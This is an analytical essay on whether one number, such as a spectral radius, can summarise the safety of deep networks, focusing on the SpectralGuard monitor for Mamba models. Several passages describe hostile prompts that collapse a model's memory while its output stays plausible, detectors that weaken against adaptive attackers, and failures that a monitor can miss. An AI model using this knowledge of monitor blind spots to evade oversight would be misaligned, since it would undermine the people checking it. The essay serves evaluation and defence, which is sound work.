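# Can one number, such as a spectral radius, summarise the safety of a deep network?

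## The spectral radius and what a one-number safety summary has to do

The spectral radius of a square matrix measures the long-run rate at which a quantity grows or shrinks when it is repeatedly multiplied by that matrix. Control engineers use it to predict whether a system will settle or grow without bound. A deep network is a long chain of matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions in between, so one might hope to learn something about its safety from the same number.

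Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, argued that one number can summarise safety, at least for state space models. These are language models, such as Mamba, that carry what they have read in a state of fixed size and update it at every token (a word or a piece of one). Bonetto describes the spectral radius of the updating matrix as "a single interpretable scalar predicting memory capacity and reasoning performance", and builds a monitor that raises an alert when the number falls too low. This claim is narrower than a verdict on a whole network, but the spectral radius is still a clear case of a scalar summary, which is one number, computed from a network or its behaviour, that stands in for fuller information. Whether it is a good substitute depends on what it measures and what decision it is used for.

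### Eigenvalues, the spectral radius and the spectral norm

A matrix turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another, usually changing both its length and its direction. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector that the matrix M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. The spectral radius, written ρ(M), is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, which can be negative or complex. The spectral norm, written ‖M‖, is the largest factor by which M can multiply a vector's length in a single application, and it is never smaller than ρ(M).

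The two can lie far apart, as a very small matrix shows:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix M = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] takes the vector (0, 1) to (2, 0), which is twice as long. M stretches no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm is 2. Applying M twice takes every vector to zero. Both eigenvalues are 0, so the spectral radius is also 0. This correctly describes the long run but doesn't reflect the doubling in the first step, and the spectral radius would still be 0 if the 2 in M were 2,000.

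Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, uses a less extreme example, a matrix with 0.9 in both diagonal entries and 5 in the upper right corner. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out, but a disturbance along the second coordinate grows about fivefold in the first step. Under repeated multiplication, it reaches about nineteen times its original size around the tenth step and drops below its starting size only at the 55th. A process that stops after ten steps would therefore end before the disturbance decays.

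By Gelfand's formula, the spectral radius ρ(M) is the limit of ‖Mᵏ‖^(1/k) as k grows, which is the worst-case growth per step, averaged over infinitely many steps. For some matrices, including every diagonal or symmetric matrix, ρ equals the norm. For other matrices, a norm much larger than ρ is a sign that disturbances can grow before they fade.

### Which matrix?

A deep network has no spectral radius until someone picks a matrix, and different picks measure quite different things.

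Weight matrices are the obvious candidates, since they hold what the network has learned. But a weight matrix often has different numbers of inputs and outputs, so it is not square and has no eigenvalues. Work at this level tends to use the spectral norm instead. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), for instance, caps the norm of the weight matrices during training to limit how far the output can move when the input does. The spectral radius is a poor fit even for a square weight matrix, because it describes long-run growth when the same matrix is applied repeatedly, and an ordinary network applies each matrix once before moving on to a different layer. Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco (2025), in *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius*, address this by treating a network as a sequence of different maps and computing a joint spectral radius, the worst growth rate over every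 order in which maps from a given family could follow one another. Their results require special maps, such as layers whose weights are all non-negative.

The spectral radius is a much better fit for a recurrent network, which does multiply repeatedly by a transition matrix to carry its state from one step to the next. In Mamba, the spectral radius ρ of this matrix measures how slowly the most persistent part of the state fades. The matrix changes with every token, but if ρ stayed at 0.99, about 37% of that part would remain after a hundred steps. A lower ρ means faster forgetting. At 0.3, as Bonetto points out, about six millionths would remain after ten steps.

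Looped language models carry the opposite risk, that activations explode, because they pass their activations through the same block of layers several times before producing an output. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found in *Parcae* that training runs that diverged had learned a transition with ρ of 1 or more, while runs that converged kept ρ below 1. (They often call this quantity the "spectral norm"; the two are equal for the diagonal matrix in their own design.) Trained looped models can have a ρ well below 1. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives values between 0.24 and 0.52 for four of them. Bonetto puts trained state space models at about 0.95 to 0.99. So a ρ of 0.5 is unremarkable in a looped model, but in Mamba it would mean that even the slowest-fading part of the memory halves at every token.

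The transition matrix leaves out the nonlinear parts of the network, which do most of the computation. Including them requires the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries each give how much one output changes per tiny change in one input. The Jacobian depends on the input, so a network has a different one for every text it processes. The Jacobian for a full sequence would not fit in memory, so *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes it one piece of a transformer block at a time and takes the spectral norm of each piece. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses a matrix for the step from one layer to the next, whose ρ is roughly the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks per layer.

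In looped models, researchers usually take the Jacobian at a fixed point, a state that the loop maps to itself. A spectral radius below 1 there means that small disturbances eventually fade. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out the drawback that the input fades too if the loop receives it only at the start. The spectral radius at one iteration also doesn't describe the whole run, so *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) penalises the Jacobian's spectral radius at randomly chosen iterations during training.

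Buehlmaier's measurements show how much the choice of matrix matters within one network, a small looped transformer with random weights. Each pass keeps 30% of the previous state, so the transition matrix has a spectral radius of 0.30. The Jacobian of the full loop, taken where the state has settled, has an average spectral radius of 0.84 and an average spectral norm of 1.88. Either 0.30 or 0.84 could fairly be called the network's spectral radius, but only the norm shows that a disturbance can nearly double in one pass.

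A fourth option is to use the Hessian, H, which describes the network's training rather than its operation. It is the matrix of curvatures of the training loss, which measure how sharply the network's error bends as its weights change. If the loss were a perfect bowl, each training step with learning rate η would multiply the distance to the bottom by the matrix I − ηH. Training would then be stable as long as that matrix had a spectral radius of at most 1, which means that the largest eigenvalue of H must not exceed 2/η. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied language models of up to 787 million parameters and found that training often runs close to a threshold of this kind. In one run, the bowl-shaped approximation stayed stable at the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate, although the real loss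 did not diverge. The pattern disappeared when the learning rate or the batch of examples per step became small enough. Such measurements take a lot of computation, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that most earlier ones stopped at networks of around 10 million parameters. They help to assess whether training will go smoothly, but a network that trains smoothly can still do harm in use.

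### What people mean by safety

The meaning of "safety" is also unsettled. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes under uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data and surroundings. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a simpler definition, under which the field includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. It finds that many researchers would probably agree with this definition yet treat some of the work it covers as marginal. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises the lack of agreement on whether safety means preventing accidents or alignment with human values, and on how to quantify either. It also repeats a point from older safety engineering, that a system can meet its specification exactly and still hurt someone.

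In practice people who call a network safe usually have one or more of these properties in mind:

- It resists hostile inputs, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.
- It keeps its context, so that what it read earlier still shapes what it does later. Bonetto's term for the property at stake is "state safety".
- It refuses harmful requests.
- It is reliable, including on noisy or unfamiliar inputs.
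- It has no hidden goals, meaning aims that its developers did not intend and cannot see.
- It has limited dangerous capability, so that it could not do much damage even if someone tried to make it.

The list could be longer. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds research on topics ranging from outliers in data to corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it) and human extinction. Some items are much harder to observe than others. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists still largely cannot tell what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice alignment research works only with behaviour.

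A network can have some of these properties without the others. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient, which seems right, since a network that pursues a bad goal under all conditions is extremely robust. Some of the properties even conflict. Better memory and reliability make a model more useful to a chemist, but also to a poisoner. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) observes that a model that refused everything would come first on a test that counted only refusals. Anyone who designs a single-number summary therefore has to choose one property or decide how to weight several against each other.

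### Three jobs for one number

A scalar summary can serve as an alarm, a certificate or a comparable score, and success looks different in each case.

An alarm warns while the network is running. It succeeds if it goes off in most of the bad cases, early enough for someone to act, and rarely in harmless ones. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off. Even a 1% rate means 10,000 needless alarms a day for a service with a million harmless daily requests. An alarm can be useful without anyone understanding why it works, as long as it keeps working.

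A certificate proves a bound, for example that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer. The proof has to cover every case within its scope, its assumptions have to hold for the network in use, and the bound has to be tight enough to exclude the harm. A good track record can't replace these conditions. The last condition can fail even when the bound is correct. Buehlmaier derives an upper bound on one-step growth in looped transformers that exceeds 1 at every setting tested with a uniform carry (the fraction of the state that each pass keeps). The bound therefore never certifies in those settings that disturbances shrink from one step to the next, although small disturbances did eventually fade in every loop that settled.

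Comparable test scores help people choose between models, but even good scores don't certify that a model is safe. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research group FAR.AI, describes attacks on four models. For the weakest, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. For the two strongest, the group found no such attack, and it estimates that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000. It adds that this "is not a certificate of safety", but the difference in cost is still useful to someone choosing between the models.

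A comparable score ranks networks or sets a limit on them. It succeeds if it puts networks, including those built in different ways, in the same order as the property people care about. This must remain true when developers train towards the score, as they may if it decides sales or if there is a legal or voluntary limit on a quantity such as perplexity (how badly a model predicts text).

### When a number is enough

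For all three jobs, a number is enough to make a decision only if the same decision is right for any two networks with the same number. An alarm is used to decide whether to interrupt one network now, so the comparison is between two moments in that network's use.

The small matrix M shows that whether the spectral radius is an adequate summary depends on the decision it has to inform. M and the zero matrix both have a spectral radius of 0, which is enough to determine that no disturbance will remain in the long run under either. But the spectral radius doesn't help determine whether a disturbance could double in one step, since this can happen with M and not with the zero matrix.

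Real networks with the same spectral radius can also behave differently. Buehlmaier started the looped transformer from ten different sets of random weights, all with a transition matrix of spectral radius 0.30. Nine settled, while the tenth stayed within bounds but was still changing after 20,000 iterations. For this design, a spectral radius of 0.30 is enough to conclude that the state will not explode, as Buehlmaier proves, but not that it will settle.

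A number that fails this strict test may still be useful. If mismatched pairs are rare and the mistakes do little harm, an imperfect number can be better than a slow, laborious investigation. But someone has to show how rare the pairs are and how much harm the mistakes do, and a correlation between the number and good behaviour is not enough on its own to show either.

Four views on one-number summaries differ partly because their holders have different uses in mind. Bonetto holds that the spectral radius of a recurrent model follows directly from how the model stores its past, so monitoring it can reveal a failure that the output hides. Others trust numbers that come with a proof, even if the proof covers only one narrow property. Artificial Analysis takes a third view, that a composite score of how well each model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones helps buyers and other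 decision-makers choose between models. The fourth view is that each measure should be reported separately, as in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists each model's results on 17 benchmarks across nine risk areas.

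## The case for the spectral radius as a safety signal

Bonetto's argument depends on a difference between state space models and transformers. A transformer keeps a record of every token and can look any of them up again, whereas a state space model has only its state. If the transition matrix shrinks that state too fast, the model loses its context but may still write fluent sentences.

### How fast the state fades

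Suppose that the transition matrix Ā stays the same and nothing new comes in. After t tokens, the starting state h₀ has become Āᵗh₀. In Mamba the matrix is diagonal, so each coordinate of the state has its own eigenvalue λ, and a share λᵗ of that coordinate is left. No coordinate fades more slowly than the one with the largest eigenvalue, so

$$\|h_t\| \le \rho^t \, \|h_0\|$$

If the matrix is not diagonal, the right-hand side needs an extra factor κ, the condition number of its eigenvectors, to allow for temporary growth. Setting ρᵗ to one half gives the half-life of the slowest-fading part, ln 2 / ln(1/ρ).

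| ρ | Half-life in tokens | Share left after 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 90% |
| 0.98 | 34 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 35% |
| 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.001% |

Memory is very sensitive to the spectral radius ρ near 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 would look like noise on a dashboard, but it cuts the memory's half-life by about half.

In practice Mamba's transition matrix changes with every token:

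$$\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$$

Here A is a diagonal matrix whose negative diagonal entries are learned in training and then fixed, and Δₜ is a positive step size, or gate, that the model computes from the current token. Every diagonal entry of Āₜ therefore lies between 0 and 1. A large Δₜ pushes these entries towards 0, which clears the state and makes room for the current token, while a small Δₜ leaves the state almost unchanged. A low ρ can be a sign of useful forgetting. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the architecture, presents clearing the state as a benefit because it lets the model drop irrelevant history, for instance where one document ends and another begins.

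The diagonal form also makes ρ easy to compute, because ρ is the largest entry and can be read off without solving for eigenvalues. When Bonetto monitored all 24 layers of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, a batch of 32 sequences took 402 milliseconds instead of 350, a slowdown of about 15%.

The shrinkage multiplies over a longer stretch of text. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) writes the product of the transition matrices as a single exponential of A times the sum of the step sizes, so how much survives depends on that sum. A monitor that averages ρ can therefore miss a large difference in how much survives. If ρ is 0.98 for each of 100 tokens, 13% of the slowest-fading part remains. If ρ is 0.99 for 99 tokens and 0.01 for one, the average is still 0.98, but only 0.4% remains. The simplest version of Bonetto's monitor, also called SpectralGuard, avoids this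 problem by using the lowest value in the last ten tokens, but a healthy reset also produces a low minimum.

The best independent support for the theory comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025), which predates SpectralGuard. Wang, Cai and colleagues proved that a token's influence on later output falls at least exponentially with distance in models of this kind, at a rate set by the largest entry in any of the transition matrices. Their measurements on Mamba models of several sizes fit an exponential decline, both before and during training. They then hid a false statement in a long document and asked a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model to retrieve it. The model did worse when the statement was near the beginning, whereas a comparable transformer did about equally well wherever the statement was.

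Wang and colleagues also found a link between fading memory and robustness. They fed small images to several models as sequences of 1,024 pixels and replaced some pixels with noise. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, while noise in the first 32 left it at 66%. A model that forgets quickly depends heavily on its most recent input, which is a problem if that input is faulty or hostile. This makes ρ reasonable to monitor, whether or not SpectralGuard works.

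### SpectralGuard's main results

Bonetto first compared ρ with accuracy on a recall task in which the 130-million-parameter model had to find the value paired with a key after up to 1,000 intervening tokens. Accuracy was above 80% where ρ was at least 0.95 and below 30% where it was under 0.85, with a sharp change around 0.90.

Hostile prompts then produced a much larger change, cutting average ρ from 0.98 to 0.32 and recall accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%. The half-life of the slowest-decaying part of the memory fell from 34 tokens to less than one. Accuracy also fell on three other kinds of task, from 68% to 23% on questions about long documents, from 61% to 19% on school mathematics and from 48% to 12% on writing code.

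The best detector is a logistic regression (a simple trained classifier). Its inputs are 48 features, taken from the 24 layers, that summarise ρ and how it varies. On 250 harmless and 250 hostile prompts, it caught 245 of the hostile ones and raised 15 false alarms, giving an F1 score of 0.961 and a false positive rate of 6%. F1 falls to 0.842 against attackers who adapt to the detector.

Bonetto also argues that no monitor that reads only a model's output can catch every failure of this kind, because some hostile prompts shorten the model's memory while the output stays plausible. The proof assumes that a search for such prompts will succeed, so it is closer to a plausible argument than a theorem. Still, the conclusion seems likely, since very different states can lead to similar next words.

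If these results held up, they would make a strong case for using the spectral radius as an alarm. It has a clear meaning and takes little computation, and a log of it could help investigators after an incident. Bonetto suggests that such logs could also serve as evidence of robustness under the EU's AI Act.

### Does ρ fall when the alarm should go off?

The collapse to 0.32 and the detector's F1 of 0.961 come from different sets of prompts. For the detection tests, the harmless prompts were Wikipedia text and the hostile ones were text with shuffled words. On these prompts ρ hardly moved. Bonetto reports the following for an alarm that uses the average ρ of a single layer:

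| Model size | Average ρ, harmless | Average ρ, hostile | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.9086 | 0.9090 | 0.619 | 67% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.9205 | 0.9211 | 0.591 | 67% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.8787 | 0.8778 | 0.650 | 72% |

The theory predicts that hostile prompts lower ρ. In the two smaller models they raised it very slightly, and only in the largest did they lower it, by 0.0009. An alarm on this number does no better than one that ignores it. With equal numbers of harmless and hostile prompts, an alarm that always goes off has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which makes an F1 of 0.667. All three models score below that. The alarm on the smallest model caught 70% of hostile prompts and went off on 67% of harmless ones, which is about what one would get from a biased coin. (Its published precision and recall actually imply a false positive rate of about 58%,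 which would still be far too high to use.)

Bonetto replies that one layer is not enough, and the 24-layer detector does perform much better. But relying on it gives up the claim that a single interpretable number is enough, because the detector is a trained combination of 48 features and its score no longer has a direct meaning such as a half-life. The detector may still be a good alarm, but that doesn't show that ρ is a good alarm on its own.

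It is also unclear what the 48 features detect. Mamba computes its gates from representations that reflect nearby words, so shuffling the text probably changes the pattern of gate values whether or not it damages memory. A classifier could learn that pattern and score well without detecting memory loss. In a related experiment on GPT-2, an older transformer, Bonetto included a control that used only the wording of the prompts. The control separated harmless from hostile prompts perfectly, as did the internal measures, and Bonetto sensibly drew no conclusion about the architecture. The Mamba detector needs the same control. An even better test would use shuffled passages that leave recall intact and ordinary prose that impairs it. A detector that responds to memory loss should flag only the prose.

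The published comparison with simpler monitors is inconclusive. A filter that flags text with high perplexity scored an F1 of 0.36, which is surprisingly low given that shuffled sentences are very hard to predict. In a balanced test, its listed precision of 0.42 and recall of 0.31 would mean false alarms on 43% of harmless prompts, but the listed rate is 2%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different test.

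Even taken at face value, a 6% false positive rate is high for a monitor that blocks the model's answer. Suppose one request in a thousand is hostile. Out of a million requests, the detector would catch about 980 of the 1,000 hostile ones and block nearly 60,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. That many false alarms might be acceptable if an alarm only triggered a second, more careful check.

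### Where to set the alarm

Bonetto sets the default alarm level at a ρ of 0.30. But calibration on the 130-million-parameter model gave a level of 0.887, which set off the alarm on 33% of harmless sequences. A level of 0.85 worked better, with an F1 of 0.947 and false alarms on 6%, but raising it by 0.07 to 0.92 made the monitor useless because the alarm went off every time.

A second calibration gives perfect scores at a threshold of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.89 at 0.40, with no false alarms at either threshold. These results can't be right if the alarm goes off when ρ is below the threshold. Raising the threshold can only add alarms, so an alarm that caught every hostile prompt at 0.30 would also catch them all at 0.40, and with no false alarms its F1 would stay at 1.

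The right alarm level also depends on the architecture. Zamba2 is a hybrid that combines state space layers with attention, the mechanism by which transformers look up earlier tokens. Its average ρ was 0.294 on harmless prompts, already below the default alarm level for Mamba, and 0.256 on hostile prompts. With the alarm level lowered to 0.271, the monitor reached an F1 of 0.891. Bonetto explains that the baseline is low because attention can carry long-range information, so the state space layers can forget it, and concludes that only differences within one architecture are meaningful.

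This explanation is plausible, but it limits what ρ can be used for. Zamba2 normally has a ρ of 0.294, which gives its state a half-life of under 0.6 tokens and would be disastrous in a pure state space model. A regulator or buyer therefore could not use ρ to compare Zamba2 with a pure state space model. Even within the Mamba family, the largest model's average ρ on harmless text (0.8787) is below 0.90, the value at which recall broke down in the smallest model.

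### How long a memory the theory allows

Bonetto turns the decay law into a bound on memory length. Information from the starting state counts as lost once it is smaller than a tolerance ε relative to what later inputs can add. With W for the controllability Gramian, a matrix that measures how strongly inputs can drive the state, the horizon H in tokens satisfies

$$H \le \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\kappa \,\|h_0\|}{\varepsilon \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(W)}}\right)}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

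Bonetto reports that this gives about 1.17 million tokens at ρ = 0.98 and 45 tokens at 0.32. Neither figure follows from the stated inputs. If we use Bonetto's κ = 3 and ε = 0.00001 and assume the starting state is as large as the later inputs' contribution, the numerator is ln(300,000), or 12.6. Dividing by ln(1/0.98), or 0.0202, gives about 620 tokens. With κ = 1, the correct value for a diagonal matrix, the bound is 570 tokens. At ρ = 0.32, it is around 10 or 11.

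A much larger starting state can't plausibly explain the figure of 1.17 million, because the numerator would have to be about 23,600 and the number inside the logarithm would have more than 10,000 digits. The two published horizons are also inconsistent with each other. If only ρ changes, a fall from 0.98 to 0.32 shortens the horizon by a factor of 56, but the published figures imply a factor of 26,000. Bonetto also gives a horizon of 1,150 tokens at ρ = 0.99, which is correct for κ = 1 but should be longer than the 1.17 million given for ρ = 0.98.

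Bonetto acknowledges that a million tokens is far beyond what the experiments show, and replies that the bound is a worst-case ceiling, not a prediction. Real memory is shorter because ρ fluctuates, later inputs overwrite the state and the task imposes its own limits. These are fair points about any upper bound, but the correct ceiling is about 600 tokens, which is of the same order as the distances in the recall task, so there is no thousandfold gap to explain. The corrected arithmetic makes the theory look more relevant to practice than the published version. It also makes the collapse under hostile prompts less dramatic, though a fall from hundreds of tokens to about ten would still ruin most tasks.

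A further theorem bounds how much ρ can move when the step size Δ changes. For the 130-million-parameter model, it guarantees that a shift of 0.01 in ρ requires a change in Δ of at least 0.00000045. This guarantee is correct but almost uninformative, because practically any change to the text would change Δ by more than that. The bound is weak because it relies on a general inequality that allows matrices to grow. Mamba's matrices only shrink, and using that fact would raise the minimum change to 0.01, about 22,000 times as much.

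### Does a low ρ cause the failures?

Across 500 recall trials, Bonetto found a correlation of r = 0.49 between ρ and accuracy, so a straight line through the data would account for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.24). But in a separate regression, average ρ, its variability and the gap between the two largest eigenvalues together accounted for about 2% of the variation (R² = 0.0195).

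Bonetto attributes the low R² to a threshold effect, since a straight line will fit badly if accuracy is high above some value of ρ and low below it. This explanation has some merit, but it can't account for the difference between 24% and 2%. The correlation coefficient also measures a straight-line relationship, and on the same data a regression that includes ρ can't explain less of the variance than ρ alone does. The two results must therefore come from different samples or different outcomes. A linear fit can also explain much of the variance even when there is a threshold. If values of ρ were spread evenly and accuracy jumped from 0 to 1 in the middle of the range, the linear R² would be 0.75. The next step would be to fit a threshold model to one set of prompts and test how well it predicts accuracy on another.

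To show causation, Bonetto ran an experiment that capped ρ directly without changing the model's weights. This is much better than relying on correlations, but the cap multiplies the whole transition matrix by a constant, so it shrinks every eigenvalue. If a layer has eigenvalues of 0.995, 0.7 and 0.3, capping ρ at 0.5 changes them to about 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. All of the memory then fades faster, including parts that held only the last few words. To isolate ρ, one would have to lower only the largest eigenvalue, then compare that with lowering only the smaller ones.

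The results are also too extreme to support a threshold at 0.90. Accuracy was 100% with no cap and fell to 0% when all layers were capped at 0.99. It was also 0% with a cap of 0.50. Capping a single layer at 0.99 reduced accuracy to 2%. Yet in the first recall experiment, the model did well whenever ρ was naturally above 0.95. Bonetto rightly answers that forcing ρ down in every layer at every token is different from observing a naturally high value. This probably explains part of the discrepancy, but it doesn't explain the collapse after capping one layer. The experiment shows that altering the transition matrices can destroy recall, but not that natural differences in ρ determine whether recall succeeds.

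### Memory failures that ρ can miss

SpectralGuard's detection guarantee depends on the assumption that any prompt that badly damages memory will push ρ below the alarm level. Bonetto acknowledges that this assumption is empirical and that an attack could corrupt particular parts of the state without changing ρ. Work on ordinary memory failures gives good reason to take that possibility seriously.

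Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models a name, followed by a long phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models did not need to store the whole book, but they still did poorly as it grew longer. Putting a one-word marker in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

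The gates accounted for the difference. Copying the gate values for about ten tokens (the digits of the number) from the marked version to the unmarked one raised accuracy almost to the marked level. Scaling up the gates on the same tokens made recall nearly perfect, and scaling them down brought it close to zero. Yarden and colleagues conclude that the models usually identify the relevant entry at too late a layer. By the time the gates reflect it, the layers that should have stored the number have already processed it.

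This is a problem for ρ as a measure of memory. A larger gate value means a larger Δ, and so a lower ρ at that token. In this experiment, lowering ρ at the right ten tokens restored recall. The average ρ over the whole phone book would barely change, and a monitor that flags low values would come closer to raising an alarm just as the model stored the right answer.

A persistently high ρ can also be harmful, so an alarm that goes off only when ρ is low would miss some failures. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) attributes failures of Mamba-2 on very long texts to an inability to forget. The state has limited room, so old information that fades too slowly interferes with new information, and the model can fail to retrieve even recent tokens. Lu and colleagues warn that eigenvalues very close to 1 can make the state grow too large as the text lengthens, while those near 0 make it vanish. In their measurements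 on one Mamba-2 model, the largest state norm rose from 131 at 1,000 tokens to 1,331 at 8,000. Their remedy compresses the large eigenvalues and raises the small ones.

Lu and colleagues also found a mixture of eigenvalues near 0 and near 1 in every layer of that model. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) interprets the eigenvalues as each layer's ability to retain memory, with different layers working on different timescales. The largest eigenvalue describes only the slowest timescale, which may not be the one that holds the fact a user needs. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) notes that earlier research had mostly established when Mamba forgets, leaving open what it forgets. The second question can matter more for safety, because forgetting an instruction not to delete files can cause harm, unlike forgetting a greeting.

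How much ρ captures also depends on the version of Mamba. According to *TIDES* (2026), Mamba-2 has a single decay rate per head (one of several parallel units in a layer), so ρ fully describes how a head's memory fades. *Mamba-3* (2026) adds complex numbers to the state to help the model track changing situations. Its eigenvalues have both a size and an angle, and the angle rotates the state at each token. ρ depends only on the size, so a fault in the rotation would not change it.

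### Other uses in language models

Other researchers in 2026 have used a spectral radius (ρ) to study whether a process settles. Prairie and colleagues show that a common looped-model design, which adds the input back in on each pass, carries the previous state forward unchanged, so the linear part has a ρ of exactly 1. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* shows that if the full Jacobian at a fixed point has a ρ above 1, almost every nearby state eventually moves away from that point.

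The linear part alone doesn't determine whether a model is stable. In one dimension, as Buehlmaier explains, each pass multiplies a small disturbance by a + f′, where a is the share of the state carried over and f′ is the slope of the nonlinear block. Even if a is well below 1, a + f′ may not be. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* adds that the linear analysis doesn't apply to models that rescale their state on each pass. Huginn is one of these models, so its ρ of 0.24, the lowest of the four values the paper reported, is not good evidence that it is stable.

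*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* uses the spectral radius, ρ, to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. The paper tracks two geometric properties of documents through the layers and fits a small matrix to the changes. Deviations grew by about 2% per layer in 156 untrained networks and shrank by about 1% per layer in eight trained models. This is an interesting result about training, but a model trained to do harm would presumably also fall on the trained side.

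Language models tend to correct a mistake when it comes from a user but miss the same mistake in their own output. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) make the bolder claim that this blind spot occurs if and only if a product of Jacobians has a spectral radius of at least 1. They report that their predictions match measured rates with a typical error of 3.2%. But the model applies this product only once, whereas the spectral radius describes the effect of applying it endlessly. They also assume that if an error grows, the model cannot detect it.

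The theory also predicts that a corrective word such as "Wait" will fix the problem if its strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 1 or more, which is exactly when the blind spot should exist, this threshold is zero or negative, so any such word should work. In the cited experiments, however, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so it did not always work. The theory needs to be corrected before the close match can count as strong evidence.

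Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, applied the idea to groups of language models that exchange messages. They compared a chain of 12 agents, a star in which a judge combines four proposals at each step, and a mesh in which agents criticise one another's proposals and then vote. They computed a matrix for each communication pattern that adds up direct and indirect influence. Its spectral radius, ρ, was 1 for the chain and 10 for the other two, so on a simple reading the chain should have been the most stable.

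The chain had the largest errors, with an average cumulative error of 2,094 over 100 trials of a 12-step task, against 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star. Parks and Alharthi report a rank correlation of −1 between the spectral radius and error, but the star and mesh have the same spectral radius, which makes the correlation about −0.87. They rightly call the work a case study, since three arrangements are too few to establish a general rule, but their explanation is convincing. In a chain, each agent adds a small mistake and passes it on, while the star and the mesh average several answers and so cancel some of the mistakes. The spectral radius describes how an existing disturbance spreads, and here most of the error came from new disturbances at every step.

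## The case for numbers that come with a proof

SpectralGuard depends on an observed link between ρ and memory failures. People who favour certificates want a proved bound instead. The best-developed work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Here the number is a certified radius, a distance around an input within which no change can alter the network's answer.

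### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A function has a Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this leads to a certificate. An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. The margin m is the gap between the top two scores. Suppose that an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values). The list of scores then moves by at most Ld. The gap closes fastest if the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, in which case it shrinks by √2 times the distance that the list moves. The label therefore can't change as long as √2Ld is less than m, which gives the certified radius:

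$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

If L is known, computing r takes a single run of the network. Neither m nor L alone measures robustness, since doubling every score doubles both and changes no prediction. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, with a margin of only 0.34.

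For a linear layer, L in this formula is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, and the spectral radius ρ can't replace it. Using ρ would give the earlier example matrix M an infinite certified radius, because its ρ is 0, even though M can double a disturbance. The joint spectral radius that Deidda and colleagues study can't replace L either, because it describes growth in the limit of infinite depth.

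### Why the bound is often loose

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is computationally hard, so people usually multiply the constants of its layers instead. The product is a valid upper bound but can be far too high. For example, if a network has ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.5, and the nonlinear steps between them never increase distances, the product is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7. A margin of 2 then certifies a radius of about 0.025. If the true constant were 5, using it with the same margin would certify a radius of 0.28, more than eleven times as large.

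The product is so high because it is calculated as if every layer stretches most in the same direction as the layer before it. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing, but the product of their norms is still 4.

Designers can avoid this problem by using only layers that never increase distances, so that the product is at most 1. Most use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Some add a training penalty for weights that are not orthogonal, but this makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. Others compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers, or restrict each training step so that the weights stay orthogonal. Training also has to reward large margins, because a network with a constant of 1 and tiny margins has certificates that are correct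 but cover too small a radius to be useful.

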